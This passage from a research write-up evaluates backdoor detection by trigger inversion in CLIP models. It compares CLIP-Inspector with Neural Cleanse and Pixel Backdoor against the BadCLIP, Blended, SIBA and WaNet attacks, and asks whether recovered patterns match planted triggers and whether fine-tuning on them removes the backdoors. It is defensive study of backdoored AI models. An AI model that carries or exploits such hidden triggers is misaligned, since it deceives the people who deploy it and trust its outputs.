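$$\max_{\lVert\delta_c\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta_c)-\max_{k\ne c}\ell_k(x+\delta_c)\Big],$$

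where $\ell_k$ is the score of class $k$. The bracket is the lead of class $c$ over its strongest competitor. After a single pass through the photographs, CLIP-Inspector flags a class if its pattern has both an unusually high success rate and an unusually large lead.

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four backdoored ones on each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. The table shows how many of the ten target classes each method found for each attack, and how many other classes it wrongly flagged in the backdoored models. Pixel Backdoor is another inversion method, which is biased toward triggers that change few pixels.

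| Method | BadCLIP | Blended | SIBA | WaNet | Classes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Pixel Backdoor | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 45 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 121 |

Neural Cleanse did badly here, but it works best on ordinary visible patches, and none of these attacks uses one. CLIP-Inspector might fail on such a patch. In the vision transformers of Karayalçin and colleagues, small pixel changes hardly ever moved clean images along the BadNets direction, even with a limit of 8 steps.

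### The planted trigger or another input that works?

Like targeted PGD, trigger inversion can reach the target class without using the backdoor. In the clean Caltech-101 model, Neural Cleanse found a pattern that sent 99.6% of images to the comparison class. CLIP-Inspector's patterns are more informative because it limits them more tightly. Its pattern for the same class worked on only 7.5% of images in the clean model, while its patterns for the target classes worked on 73% of images in the model backdoored with WaNet and 99% in the one backdoored with Blended. Abad and colleagues' work on alternative triggers lacks this kind of comparison with a clean network.

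Even so, most of these patterns can't be the planted triggers. CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint, fixed pattern added to every image, and only BadCLIP's trigger has that form. A warp is not a fixed added pattern, and the Blended trigger changes some pixels by at least 40 steps, ten times CLIP-Inspector's limit. Jindal and colleagues point out that the recovered and planted BadCLIP triggers have similar SSIM scores, 0.94 and 0.96, but these scores compare each triggered image with its clean version, so they show that both patterns are faint without establishing that they look alike.

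One experiment suggests that the recovered pattern can differ from the planted trigger even for BadCLIP. Jindal and colleagues retrained the backdoored models to ignore slightly altered copies of the trigger. On ImageNet, the planted trigger then worked on 72% of images and the recovered pattern on 99%, although the two were tested on different images.

Repairing the models gives better evidence of a connection. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned them on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered pattern, and compared this with three other kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows how often, in percent, the planted trigger still worked.

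| Fine-tuning images | BadCLIP | Blended | SIBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 99.0 | 99.7 | 66.3 | 92.7 |
| Clean | 85.2 | 87.3 | 8.3 | 82.6 |
| With random noise | 73.3 | 40.0 | 8.6 | 86.5 |
| With a pattern recovered for another class | 60.3 | 56.0 | 5.4 | 70.0 |
| With the pattern recovered for the target class | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

For BadCLIP, Blended and WaNet, only fine-tuning that used the pattern recovered for the target class nearly disabled the planted trigger. The recovered pattern and the planted trigger must therefore share much of the processing that leads to the target class, even when they look nothing alike. SIBA provides no evidence either way because every kind of fine-tuning removed its trigger.

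Inversion is most likely to recover a recognizable trigger when the trigger is a patch, as the BadNets result in *REFINE* suggests, because a search restricted to a small mask has few other ways to reach the target class. For warps and blends, inversion more often finds a substitute, a different pattern that also produces the target class. Comparing the activations from the substitute and the planted trigger at each layer would show where the network starts to process them similarly. A fixed pattern that substitutes for WaNet's warp contains no warp for early layers to detect, so the activations may converge only after the network has turned the warp into a signal that the fixed pattern also produces.
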